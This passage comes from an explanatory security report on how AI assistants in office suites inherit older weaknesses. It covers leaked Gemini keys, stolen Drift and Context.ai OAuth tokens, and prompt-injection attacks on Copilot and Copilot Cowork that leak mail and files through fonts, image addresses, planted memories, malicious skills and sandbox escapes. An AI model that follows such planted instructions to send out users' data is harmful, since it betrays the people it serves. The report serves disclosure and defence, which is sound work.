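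Barradell-Johns promised further research on Restricted View. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a fix or said whether it considers the agent's behaviour a bug.

### Who can write to the index

Oversharing usually means that too many people can read a file, but who can write one can matter just as much. ConfusedPilot showed this in 2024 with Eve's forged sales report, which misled Bob.

Eve had to share her report with Bob, but if she could edit a site that the whole company reads, the same report could reach anyone who asked Copilot about jacket sales. Changing an existing document might work even better, because edits reach the index immediately and colleagues are more likely to believe a report they already know.

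Barradell-Johns mentions a related risk for custom agents, which companies build around chosen sites or data. An attacker who controls that data may be able to influence the agent's later answers. Pen Test Partners lists this as a possibility but did not demonstrate it. Microsoft has had time to change Copilot since the ConfusedPilot experiments, so the same forged report might not work today. But the assistant still has to rely on the documents its search returns, and the suite's labels don't help it choose between them. A "Confidential" label indicates how carefully to handle a document, and a forged report can carry it as easily as a genuine one.

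An attacker who takes over the file server would not need permission to edit anything. In July 2025, in a campaign known as ToolShell, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint Server to run their own code on many organisations' servers and steal cryptographic keys. But organisations run SharePoint Server on their own machines, and Microsoft said the flaws did not affect SharePoint Online, the cloud service that Copilot normally searches.

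ToolShell is therefore not known to be a case of an assistant inheriting a flaw, and there appears to be no public evidence that the attackers misused or misled one. The flaw could in principle have affected Copilot, because Microsoft lets organisations use connectors to add content from their own servers to Copilot's index. If a company had connected a compromised server, an attacker who altered the server's files might have been able to change Copilot's answers without entering the Microsoft cloud.

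## Keys and access tokens that gain new powers

To open a company's data, programs usually send a key or token instead of signing in as an employee would. The receiving service checks this string of characters, and anyone who obtains a copy can often get the same access. AI products have made some of these strings more dangerous. Google added an AI service that accepted keys its customers had already published. In two other cases, attackers stole tokens from the makers of AI tools and used them to reach Salesforce records and Google Workspace accounts.

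### Identifiers, API keys and OAuth tokens

Suppose a shop wants a map of its branches on its website. The shop's developer sets up a project in Google Cloud, Google's platform for building and running software, and gets a key for Google Maps. The developer pastes the key into the web page, and each visitor's browser sends it to Google to load the map. The key is a public identifier that Google uses to decide whose account to charge. It can't be secret because every visitor's browser needs it.

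Other API keys work more like passwords. An API (application programming interface) lets one program use the functions of another. If an API holds private data or costs money to use, the company behind it may accept a key as proof that a request is legitimate. The developer then has to keep the key on a server that visitors can't read. Both kinds are called API keys, and Google issued both in the same format, so a developer couldn't tell from the key whether it was safe to publish.

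An OAuth token is a standing permission for one application to use a person's data in another. When an employee connects a scheduling app to Google Workspace, Google lists the permissions the app requests, such as reading the calendar, and asks the employee to agree. The app never receives the employee's password. Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel Context AI Incident Means for You* that Google instead gives the app an access token and a refresh token, which the app stores on its own servers. The access token lets the app reach the data but normally expires soon. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the app uses it to get new access tokens.

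The employee may have to pass multifactor authentication before granting the app access, but the app doesn't repeat that check each time it fetches data. A thief who copies the tokens can therefore skip the check too. The access usually lasts until somebody revokes the tokens, even if the employee stopped using the app long ago.

### How a Maps key came to open Gemini

In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon recounts that Google had told developers for more than a decade that keys like the shop's were not secrets. The Maps documentation included instructions to put the key directly in the page. The security checklist for Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, also described its keys as not secret. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked keys and published the research in February 2026.

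The Gemini API, which lets developers use Google's models in their own software, accepted the same kind of key. For the shop, the trouble would develop in this order:

1. The developer creates a Maps key and publishes it, as Google instructs. A stranger who copies it can do little except run up Maps charges.
2. Two years later, a colleague switches on the Gemini API in the same project to try out an idea.
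3. The published key now opens the Gemini API too. The key looks the same as before, and Google sends no warning.

An attacker could then copy the key from the page and use Gemini at the shop's expense, or use up the shop's quota so that its AI features stopped working. According to Leon, the attacker could also reach documents and other data that the shop had stored through the Gemini API. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), an unofficial log of changes to Google's documentation, records a note from August 2026 that users can't download files they uploaded this way. But an attacker with the key could presumably ask Gemini what the files contain.

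Leon calls this a privilege escalation, in which someone gains rights they were never meant to have, rather than a misconfiguration, which would be the customer's mistake. Leon argues that the key was harmless when the developer published it and became dangerous only later.

Google's Maps documentation also told developers to restrict a key before using it on a live site, as the marketing news site PPC Land points out, and a key restricted to the Maps API would not have given access to Gemini. But Google's console created unrestricted keys by default, and a developer could have followed the advice by restricting the key to the shop's website instead. That offers little protection, because an attacker's program can falsely report that its requests come from that site.

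"Escalation" fits less well if the project already had Gemini switched on when the developer created the Maps key. In that case, a bad default setting made the key too powerful from the start. Leon also criticises that default, but the count of exposed keys doesn't separate the two situations.

### What the scan found

Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to PPC Land, the archive covered 2.29 billion pages. The company found 2,863 keys that the Gemini API accepted. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a product's public website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, so whoever put it there can't have intended it to give access to Gemini.

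Willison (2026) notes that the researchers tested the keys by requesting the API's list of models. This confirmed that a key worked without opening anybody's files, so the scan can't show how many of the projects held private data. The true number of exposed keys was probably higher, since Common Crawl covers only part of the web and leaves out mobile apps.

According to PPC Land, the mobile security company Quokka separately scanned 250,000 apps and found more than 35,000 different Google keys written into the code of 39.5% of them. That is almost 99,000 apps, so many of them must have shared keys. Quokka's figure includes Google keys of all kinds, and the report doesn't give the number that could open Gemini.

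### From "intended" to a bug

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. That was true in a narrow sense, because an unrestricted key works with every API enabled in its project.

The researchers objected and sent examples of Google's own exposed keys. On 2 December Google reclassified the report from a "Customer Issue" to a "Bug", raised its severity and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking exposed keys from using Gemini. In January 2026 it formally classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, the term Leon had used.

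Truffle Security had given Google 90 days before publication. The underlying fix was still unfinished when that period ended on 19 February 2026, and Leon's article appeared about a week later. Google updated the Firebase checklist around the same time, but PPC Land found that it still described keys as safe to publish, with no exception for projects that used Gemini.

Unrestricted keys kept working for almost four more months. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays several reports of unexpected bills. A small business owner in Canada reported a bill of $10,000, another developer reported one of $1 million, and a third, on Reddit, reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. The Reddit developer normally spent $180 a month, according to PPC Land.

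The victims reported these incidents themselves. The developer on Reddit described a stolen Gemini key, which may not have started out as a Maps key. All three noticed the misuse because they had to pay for it, but someone whose files an attacker had read might never find out.

### The new keys and the September cut-off

To address this, Google introduced a different kind of key for Gemini, called an authorization key, or auth key. A standard key identifies only a project, while an auth key belongs to a service account. A service account is an identity that a program uses in Google Cloud, and an administrator can give it specific permissions. By default, an auth key works only with the Gemini API. Google says it can also quickly block an auth key that its systems detect as leaked.

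Google planned the change in stages during 2026:

| Date | Planned change | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | The Gemini API blocks unrestricted keys that have been unused for a long time | Yes |
| 28 May | New keys from AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers, are auth keys | Yes |
| 19 June | The Gemini API rejects all unrestricted standard keys | Yes |
| September | The Gemini API rejects restricted standard keys as well | Apparently not |

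Google confirmed the June change in a forum announcement, citing unauthorised use and billing risks. There is no such confirmation for the September change. In mid-September, Google's documentation still announced the final cut-off, but Tech Dev Notes records that Google removed the notice on the 26th.

Google's removal of the notice does not necessarily mean that it now rejects all standard keys. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide based on Google's documentation and updated on 29 November, lists only unrestricted standard keys as rejected. It also advises developers whose Gemini requests have started failing to restrict their key or create a new one. Restricting a standard key would not help if Google rejected them all.

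The Gemini API release notes (Google, 2026) have no entry for a September cut-off in the period up to 13 October. This is weak evidence that the cut-off didn't happen, since the notes don't mention the June change either. Google most likely postponed or dropped the cut-off, and it does not appear to have explained why.

The June change mattered most for keys like the shop's. A standard key that still works with Gemini must have a list of permitted APIs, and enabling Gemini in the project doesn't add it to that list. A developer can still add Gemini by hand to the list for a key that is already public. Abbi Labs, which sells security scans, says AI coding agents sometimes do this because they reuse whatever key they find in the project. Firebase's documentation now warns developers never to allow Gemini on a public key.

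### Why it matters for a productivity suite

The exposed keys gave access to Google Cloud projects, but not to Gmail, Drive or any other part of a company's Google Workspace, where Gemini relies on the employee's own sign-in. A Workspace document was at risk only if somebody had uploaded a copy through the Gemini API.

The mechanism can still apply to a suite, because what a key or token can do depends on the services that accept it. A vendor can add a service, or a function to an existing one, without changing the key and without its owner noticing. Suppose a company let a room-booking app read its calendar years ago. If the vendor later added AI summaries of meetings to the calendar entries, the app might be able to read those too. It would have gained access much as the shop's key did.

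This goes further than oversharing because the Maps key gained new access, whereas the engineer in the salary example could already open the file.

Leon writes that the Gemini API "inherited a key management architecture built for a different era", and the case fits the definition of an inherited vulnerability. If the shop switched off the Gemini API, its key would still be public, but an attacker could again do little with it except run up Maps charges.

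### The theft of Drift's tokens

An AI product can also expose the services it connects to. Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including an AI chat agent called Drift. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and an attacker obtained the OAuth tokens for those connections.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report for Google's threat intelligence group and its security consultancy, Mandiant, describes how an attacker exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The attacker used ordinary database queries to count and retrieve records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases.

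The investigators think the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and the data company Snowflake. Support cases are likely to contain them because people sometimes paste a password or key into a request for help. One stolen token could therefore give the attacker access to systems that had no connection to Drift.

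Google told The Hacker News that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025). Some of them may have lost nothing. The attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still check whether they were affected.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft initially said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. But on 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. A customer who used only the email connection would have had no reason to act before 28 August.

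The attacker could reach only Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Google revoked the tokens, disabled the connection between Workspace and Drift, and notified the affected administrators. It advised all Drift customers to treat any token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

Google also said that nobody had compromised Workspace itself and that the thefts did not come from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Google has an interest in defending Workspace, but both statements fit the evidence, because the two services received valid tokens and returned data that those tokens covered. The weakness was not in the suite, so by the strict definition this was not an inherited vulnerability.

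### Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025 a small company, Context.ai, released AI Office Suite, a consumer product in which AI agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai.

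The security company Trend Micro traces the attack to about February 2026, when malware called Lumma Stealer infected Context.ai. In March Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, where, according to Agarwal, it stored its users' tokens. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the product.

But Context.ai did not learn until April, after Vercel provided information about its own break-in, that the intruder had probably copied some of the tokens. Shutting down the product would not by itself have cancelled the stolen copies, because Google's servers accept a token until it expires or somebody revokes it.

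Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems and decrypted some of its customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back later, and the attacker obtained only variables without this mark.

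Neither company explains how a token that gave access to some of an employee's data led to control of the whole account. This is only a guess, but if the token let the attacker read mail, it could have exposed password-reset links and sign-in codes, like the code in Varonis' SearchLeak example.

Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April 2026 and said it affected "a limited subset" of customers. It later found a few more victims, along with a few customer accounts that seemed to have been compromised separately. Together with GitHub, Microsoft and others, it checked the software packages it publishes, which other developers build into their own programs, and found no tampering. Vercel told customers to replace exposed keys and passwords before deleting a project, because a stolen database password still works after the project is deleted. It closed the incident on 16 October.

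Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply chain attack, because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and then through Vercel to reach its customers. Vercel says the compromise of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations.

Vercel says the incident began with the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's Workspace settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both explanations can be true, because the theft at Context.ai would not have given the attacker a token for Vercel's Workspace if Vercel had blocked the connection.

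### Attacks that did not need to trick a model

The Drift and Context.ai thefts had real victims, whereas researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, GeminiJack and SearchLeak in tests. The methods also differed. Arcade's *Vercel, Context.ai and the OAuth Hoarding Problem* says the Context.ai theft involved neither prompt injection nor a bug in a language model, and attributes the theft to storing long-lived tokens with broad permissions. Arcade sells software for controlling what agents can access, so this diagnosis suits its business. But neither the statements from Context.ai and Vercel nor Google's report on Drift mention a manipulated model.

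Salesforce customers faced both kinds of risk in the same summer. Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce eleven days before the Drift thefts began. ForcedLeak worked only if an employee asked the agent about the planted text, but the attacker who had Drift's tokens could query Salesforce directly.

Stolen tokens also work more reliably than injected instructions. Copilot sometimes refused or ignored Permiso's planted text, but a service that receives a valid token normally returns whatever data the token covers. An attacker who breaks into one company that stores tokens may gain access to hundreds of others, while an attack like EchoLeak has to reach each victim separately.

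An ordinary calendar app could have lost its tokens in the same way, so it is debatable how much AI contributed. But agents give people a reason to grant broader access. An employee who wants an agent to work with mail, files and calendars has to give it access to all three, and may find it easier to allow everything than to work out what each task needs. This could explain the "Allow All" choice at Vercel, though neither company gives the employee's reasons. Two incidents are too few to show whether AI products lose tokens more often than other connected apps.

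## New abilities that run on old infrastructure

Microsoft's assistants can now display a small web page inside a chat, remember facts about the user, send messages, run code and save documents. Each ability depends on other software, such as the browser, Teams or OneDrive, and much of that software is older than the assistant. Between October 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported ways to steal data by misusing each of these abilities.

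### A web page inside the chat

In autumn 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could write a web page and preview it in the conversation. This is useful for designing a newsletter, but a web page can also make the browser load material from other sites. Rehberger's May 2026 account of the research, *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on Embrace The Red, explains how an attacker could use the preview to steal email.

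Microsoft had taken two precautions. The preview left out ordinary images, and Copilot showed the page's code until the user switched to the preview. To get past the first, Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page that loaded outside material in as many ways as possible. One method worked, which was to specify a background image in the style sheet, the code that controls the page's appearance.

The CSP still restricted where images could come from, but how strictly depended on where Copilot was running. For example, Copilot's own chat page, SharePoint and the web version of Excel had different policies. Some of the lists of allowed domains were long and included Microsoft's test sites and a domain where customers can run their own sites. Some entries contained what looked like employees' user names, so individual staff may have added domains themselves.

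Rehberger used fonts, which was easier than searching these lists for a weak entry. A web page can specify a typeface and the address to download it from, and the browser requests the font automatically, as it does an image. Copilot's CSP list for fonts was loose enough to allow Rehberger's own server. Developers have had little reason to be strict about fonts on ordinary pages.

The second precaution, the hidden preview, also failed because Copilot followed the planted instructions to open it. In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document containing the instructions and typed a greeting to Copilot. Copilot found an email with a code in it, put the email's text into the font's address and displayed the page. The text then appeared in Rehberger's server log. The attack worked in the desktop and web versions of Word and in Excel.

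Rehberger reported the flaw on 16 October 2025. Microsoft reproduced it in November and finished fixing it on 5 March 2026, under the identifier CVE-2026-24299.

Copilot inherited the weaknesses of the content security policy (CSP) in each application it was built into. Rehberger sees a lesson here for any company that makes an AI "widget", a component that other developers embed in their own pages. If a widget is safe only under a strict CSP, its safety depends on a page that somebody else maintains, so the widget's maker and the page's developer need to agree who is responsible for preventing data theft.

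### Memories that outlast the conversation

An attack that steals email through an AI assistant normally ends with the conversation, but long-term memory lets an attack continue into later ones. Microsoft added this feature to Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and turned it on by default.

Rehberger found that instructions in a document could make Copilot add or delete memories. In a light-hearted example, a planted preference made Copilot answer English questions in Mandarin. A user would notice the Mandarin at once, but might well miss the small "Memory updated" note under the prompt when Copilot stored the preference.

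Rehberger then combined the memory with the preview. The attack document was a biography of Albert Einstein with instructions buried in the middle. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot gave a normal one and then asked whether the information had been helpful. Whether the user answered yes or no, Copilot stored the attacker's memory. Nassi and colleagues used a similar delay against Gemini. According to Rehberger, delaying an attack until the user's next message sometimes gets it past a security control, and more often past the model's own caution.

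The memory contained an instruction for Copilot to open a preview whenever the user mentioned a password or code, and to put the secret into the address of a font on Rehberger's server. Even if the user deleted the biography and started a new chat about something else, Copilot would still leak any password they pasted until they found and removed the memory.

Microsoft reported the memory flaw as fixed on 6 December 2025, three months before it finished fixing the preview. In between, an attacker could presumably still steal data during a conversation but could no longer plant instructions in memory to steal it in later ones. Rehberger thinks the memory fix consisted of more model training and more filtering of incoming content. Such measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model can still follow a document's instructions to write to memory.

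The consumer version of Copilot had the same problem. Rehberger planted memories there with an uploaded file, and Microsoft reported this as fixed on the same day in December. CoSnitch, which Varonis reported that month, also wrote to the consumer memory. But Varonis may have run its tests before 6 December, so the first fix may still have been complete.

Security teams usually respond to a compromised account by changing the password, ending all open sessions and perhaps re-enrolling the device. Varonis says a planted memory in the consumer Copilot survives all three and never expires. In the enterprise version, investigators may also struggle to find out when an attack happened. Rehberger quotes Microsoft's documentation from April 2026, which says that memory actions "don't generate audit log entries" in Purview, the suite's compliance system.

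Microsoft has observed numerous real-world attempts to plant memories in assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, which it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Such a button opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in, like the links that Varonis studied, and the prompt includes an instruction to remember something. In Microsoft's example, a finance chief clicks the button on a blog post, and weeks later the assistant recommends a particular cloud provider as the best. The motive there looks like marketing, and Microsoft counted attempts, many of which may have failed. But a thief could use the same method to plant instructions like Rehberger's.

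### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Copilot Cowork is Microsoft's agent for longer tasks. According to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), it can send email, post in Teams, arrange meetings, edit Office files and reorganise folders, all with the user's permissions. In May 2026 Microsoft offered it only through a preview programme called Frontier, so relatively few companies were probably using it.

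An agent that can send messages could send a company's secrets to a stranger. Microsoft says in its documentation that Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, also from May, found that Cowork did not ask for permission to message the user it was working for, and that the user had no setting to change this.

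A message can leak data even if only the user receives it, because Outlook and Teams can load images from outside websites when the user opens it. Exempting notes to oneself from approval is easy to understand, since they seem harmless and approving each one would be annoying.

PromptArmor's attack began with a skill, a file of instructions that teaches Cowork how to do a particular task. Users often find skills online, and Cowork loads them automatically from a folder in the user's OneDrive. In PromptArmor's skill, 5 of the 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork used the skill and wrote the recap. It also collected download links for the user's files, put them in image addresses, and sent the images to the user in a Teams message. When the user opened Teams, the image requests delivered the links to the attacker.

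These links are "pre-authenticated", so anyone who has one can download the file without signing in. They make theft through an image much more serious. An image's address has room for an email's title or a short passage but not a long spreadsheet, while a download link fits however large the file is.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, though that is a small sample. In Permiso's tests of email summaries, by contrast, Copilot often ignored the planted text. PromptArmor first let Cowork choose between two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, then repeated the attack with Opus, the more advanced one. Opus searched more thoroughly for recent documents and so leaked more of them.

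Cowork's activity display showed that it had sent a Teams message but didn't show the message's malicious contents. The skill could also affect later sessions, much like a planted memory. PromptArmor warns in its guide that anyone who can write to a user's OneDrive could add a skill file like this one, and Microsoft doesn't check the skills that users install.

PromptArmor considers this a design risk rather than a specific bug, and says it published the finding for that reason. This description seems right, because Teams loaded an image and OneDrive supplied a link as they normally do. If a company switched Cowork off, both features would remain, but nothing would put private links into image addresses for an attacker.

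PromptArmor records no response from Microsoft, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced a change to the approval rule, so companies that use Cowork should assume that it can still message its own user without asking for approval. Commenting on the attack, Willison (2026) wrote that preventing agents from helping attackers get data out was still the biggest challenge in designing them.

### Code that should have no internet access

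Assistants run code to analyse spreadsheets, draw charts and convert files. If the code came from an attacker, it could do a great deal of damage, so vendors run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no connection to the internet. But a service outside the sandbox still has to move the user's files in and the results out.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* describes how code in a malicious skill could bypass Cowork's sandbox by getting a Microsoft file service outside it to contact the attacker's server. The Teams service in EchoLeak had a similar weakness, but in Cowork the attacker could also send back new commands to look through the user's mail and files and decide what to take next.

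Pressing Cowork's stop button did not reliably end the attack. The button ended the agent's turn, but programs already running in the background kept running. This is a particular problem with agents that work unattended, because a user who notices something odd will naturally assume that the button stops everything.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had mitigated the problem. PromptArmor's May article also mentions reporting a sandbox flaw, so there may have been two. According to Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026), Rubrik Zero Labs showed that August how a single Word document broke out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

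### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team was formerly Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak. Cato Networks bought Aim Labs' parent company, Aim Security, in September 2025.

All three are zero-click attacks that begin like EchoLeak, with an injection in an email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary work question. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's defences against such injections blocked none of the three.

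The team reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026. The attacks differ in how the data leaves:

| Identifier | Ability the attacker misused | How the data left | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-124115 | Showing images in an answer | Bing fetched an image address | 15 November 2026 |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Creating and saving documents | Background processing in OneDrive and SharePoint | 11 November 2026 |
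| CVE-2026-78501 | Running code | Directly from the sandbox | 17 September 2026 |

The first attack sent data out through Bing, as SearchLeak had, but didn't require the victim to click a link. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by early June, so it had either left Bing's image fetching unchanged or restricted it in a way Cato's team could get around.

The second attack didn't need the browser. Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and the planted instructions made it save one containing a link with confidential data in the address. OneDrive and SharePoint process files in the background, perhaps to prepare previews or check for malware, although the published accounts don't give the purpose. When they processed this file, one of Microsoft's servers sent the data out. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in tests this happened between one and eight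 minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document.

The CSP could not prevent this, because a server made the request instead of a browser. Closing the chat would not have helped either.

This is probably the clearest inherited vulnerability of the three. If the background processing treated all files alike, an attacker could always have made Microsoft's server contact an outside address by uploading a document. As with the Teams service in EchoLeak, attackers could use this to steal data only once Copilot could write the address.

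In the third attack, the researchers bypassed the network restrictions on Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox, and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft states in its documentation that these sandboxes have no incoming or outgoing network traffic. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and scored it 8.6 out of 10, up from an initial 7.4. Companies can also give the code interpreter to agents they build in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

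The researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Varonis also learned from Copilot's refusals when it discovered CoSnitch, but its researchers asked the questions themselves. Attackers can automate the search too, so a filter that blocks most attempts is less reassuring.

Microsoft made all three fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Cato says it knows of no affected customers or real attacks. When the findings appeared, two of the three CVE records were still empty placeholders, so most of what is public about those flaws comes from Cato.

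### Whether there has been "too little progress"

Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since they disclosed EchoLeak eighteen months earlier. Cato sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers agree, but readers can check the conclusion against what Microsoft fixed and what went wrong again.

Microsoft closed the route EchoLeak used. It removed the footnote-style links and images that Copilot's filter had missed, and none of the ReLeak attacks relied on the Teams service that had forwarded the data. But the first half of EchoLeak, from the stranger's email to the use of the employee's data, worked again almost unchanged.

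The Bing attack supports Cato's verdict best because it also repeats the second half of EchoLeak, using Bing instead of Teams. About six weeks before Cato's first report to Microsoft, Varonis had publicly shown what Bing could do.

Theft through images was known by 2023, when Rehberger reported it in Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft assistant. He says Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address it. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft nevertheless told Aim's researchers that EchoLeak was "super groundbreaking". Seeing the attack as new could help explain a slow response in 2025, but it would be a poor excuse for the Bing attack in 2026.

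The document and sandbox attacks are weaker evidence, because they show only that Copilot had more ways to send data out than Microsoft had secured. They do not show that Microsoft had failed to repair something it already knew about from EchoLeak. The difference may not matter to customers, whose data could leave either way, but it affects what Microsoft should do. Better repairs to old flaws would not have prevented these two attacks. Microsoft would have had to check, before releasing each new ability, what that ability could make other Microsoft services do.

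There are also signs of improvement. Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak, but it fixed the ReLeak sandbox flaw within 50 days of the earliest possible report date and the other two within 109 days. Shortly before his talk, Rehberger retried an attack on the consumer Copilot and found that it now consistently blocked the malicious document. An old trick for extracting Copilot's internal instructions had also stopped working. Copilot refused to list its tools too, but Rehberger got the list by asking for it in a different file format.

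Neither Cato nor Microsoft has published the most useful figure, the number of attempts an attacker needs before one succeeds. If Cato's agents had to try thousands of emails to find one that worked, Microsoft's filters have probably improved a good deal since EchoLeak, even though they eventually failed. If the agents needed only a few dozen, Cato's verdict is fair for the filters as well as for Bing.

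## How these flaws are scored, disclosed and patched

Microsoft gave a "Critical" label to SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Copilot's search page, but scored it 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored the same flaw 7.5, a high rating.

These ratings are easy to mix up. Microsoft gives both in its own record, but Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes "critical" to Varonis and the 6.5 to Microsoft. The label comes from Microsoft's in-house scale, which runs from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical. The number comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which "critical" starts at 9.0.

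### How CVSS produces a score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams. The Copilot records use version 3.1, in which an analyst chooses a value for each of eight properties. Four describe how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether the victim has to do anything. Three describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays unaltered) and availability (whether the service keeps working). The last, scope, describes whether the harm crosses a security boundary into another part of the system.

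Each value stands for a fixed number. If the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × network access × complexity × prior access × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]
- Score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to one decimal place

For SearchLeak, Microsoft and NVD agree that the attack works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77) and needs no prior access (0.85). Both also say it does serious harm to confidentiality (0.56) and none to integrity or availability. The impact score is therefore 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.595.

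Microsoft and NVD disagree only about user interaction. Microsoft says the victim has to act, which carries a weight of 0.62 and gives an exploitability score of 2.835. Adding the impact score brings the total to 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5. NVD says the victim doesn't have to act, which carries a weight of 0.85 and brings the total to 7.482, or 7.5 after rounding up.

Microsoft is right on this point, because the victim had to click a link. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/09/2026* (2026) gives the explanation "User Interaction not identified". That comparison dates from six days before Varonis published its account, and Microsoft's one-sentence description of the flaw doesn't mention a link, so an NVD analyst working from that description could not have known about the click.

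Such disagreements are common. The same comparison covers 40 Microsoft vulnerabilities, many unrelated to AI, and NVD and Microsoft did not agree on all eight values for any of them.

Other databases can add their own errors. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), an entry in the security company's vulnerability tracker, gives SearchLeak a score of 7.5 and describes it as missing authentication, whereas Microsoft describes it as command injection. The entry also gives a score of 5.7 after adjusting for the available fix, but the formula produces 5.7 from a starting score of 6.5, not 7.5.

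### EchoLeak and the preview flaw

The gap was wider for EchoLeak, the zero-click theft through Teams, which Microsoft scored 9.3 and NVD scored 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft counted a small harm to integrity and a change of scope. NVD counted neither because it had found no integrity impact and no sign that the attack crossed a security boundary, according to its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 10/24/2025* (2025). Removing the integrity harm lowers Microsoft's score to 8.6, and removing the change of scope as well lowers it to 7.5.

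Scope is hard to judge for a flaw in an AI assistant. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), a flaw in a web application that harms the user's browser changes the scope, but one that exposes the application's database usually doesn't if the application and database use the same credentials. Copilot resembles the database case because it reads mail with the employee's own permissions. But EchoLeak also got data past the browser's CSP, a security boundary.

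Microsoft recorded a change of scope for EchoLeak but not for SearchLeak, although both attacks took an employee's data past the content security policy (CSP) through another Microsoft service. With a change of scope, SearchLeak would have scored 7.4. Microsoft has not explained the difference.

Microsoft scored CVE-2026-24299, the flaw Rehberger found in Copilot's web page preview, lower still, at 5.3. It used the same values as for SearchLeak, except that it rated the attack's complexity as high, a value for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control. Rehberger's demonstration required the victim to open a document and write to Copilot, but the user interaction value already covers that.

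Microsoft's labels don't follow the scores:

| Copilot flaw | Microsoft's label | CVSS score | CVSS band |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-54130, missing authentication | Critical | 9.8 | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26133, Permiso's phishing message in a summary | Important | 7.1 | High |
| CVE-2026-42824, SearchLeak | Critical | 6.5 | Medium |
| CVE-2026-24299, the web page preview | Critical | 5.3 | Medium |

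The top and bottom rows come from STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) and *CVE-2026-24299*. The 9.8 score is odd because it is based on serious harm to integrity and availability, but Microsoft describes the flaw only as disclosing information.

A company that sorts its alerts by score would look at Permiso's phishing message before SearchLeak, while one that sorts by label would look at SearchLeak first. CISA's ratings suggest a third order, with the technical impact of the preview flaw rated "total" and that of SearchLeak "partial", although Microsoft gave SearchLeak the higher score.

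### What one number leaves out

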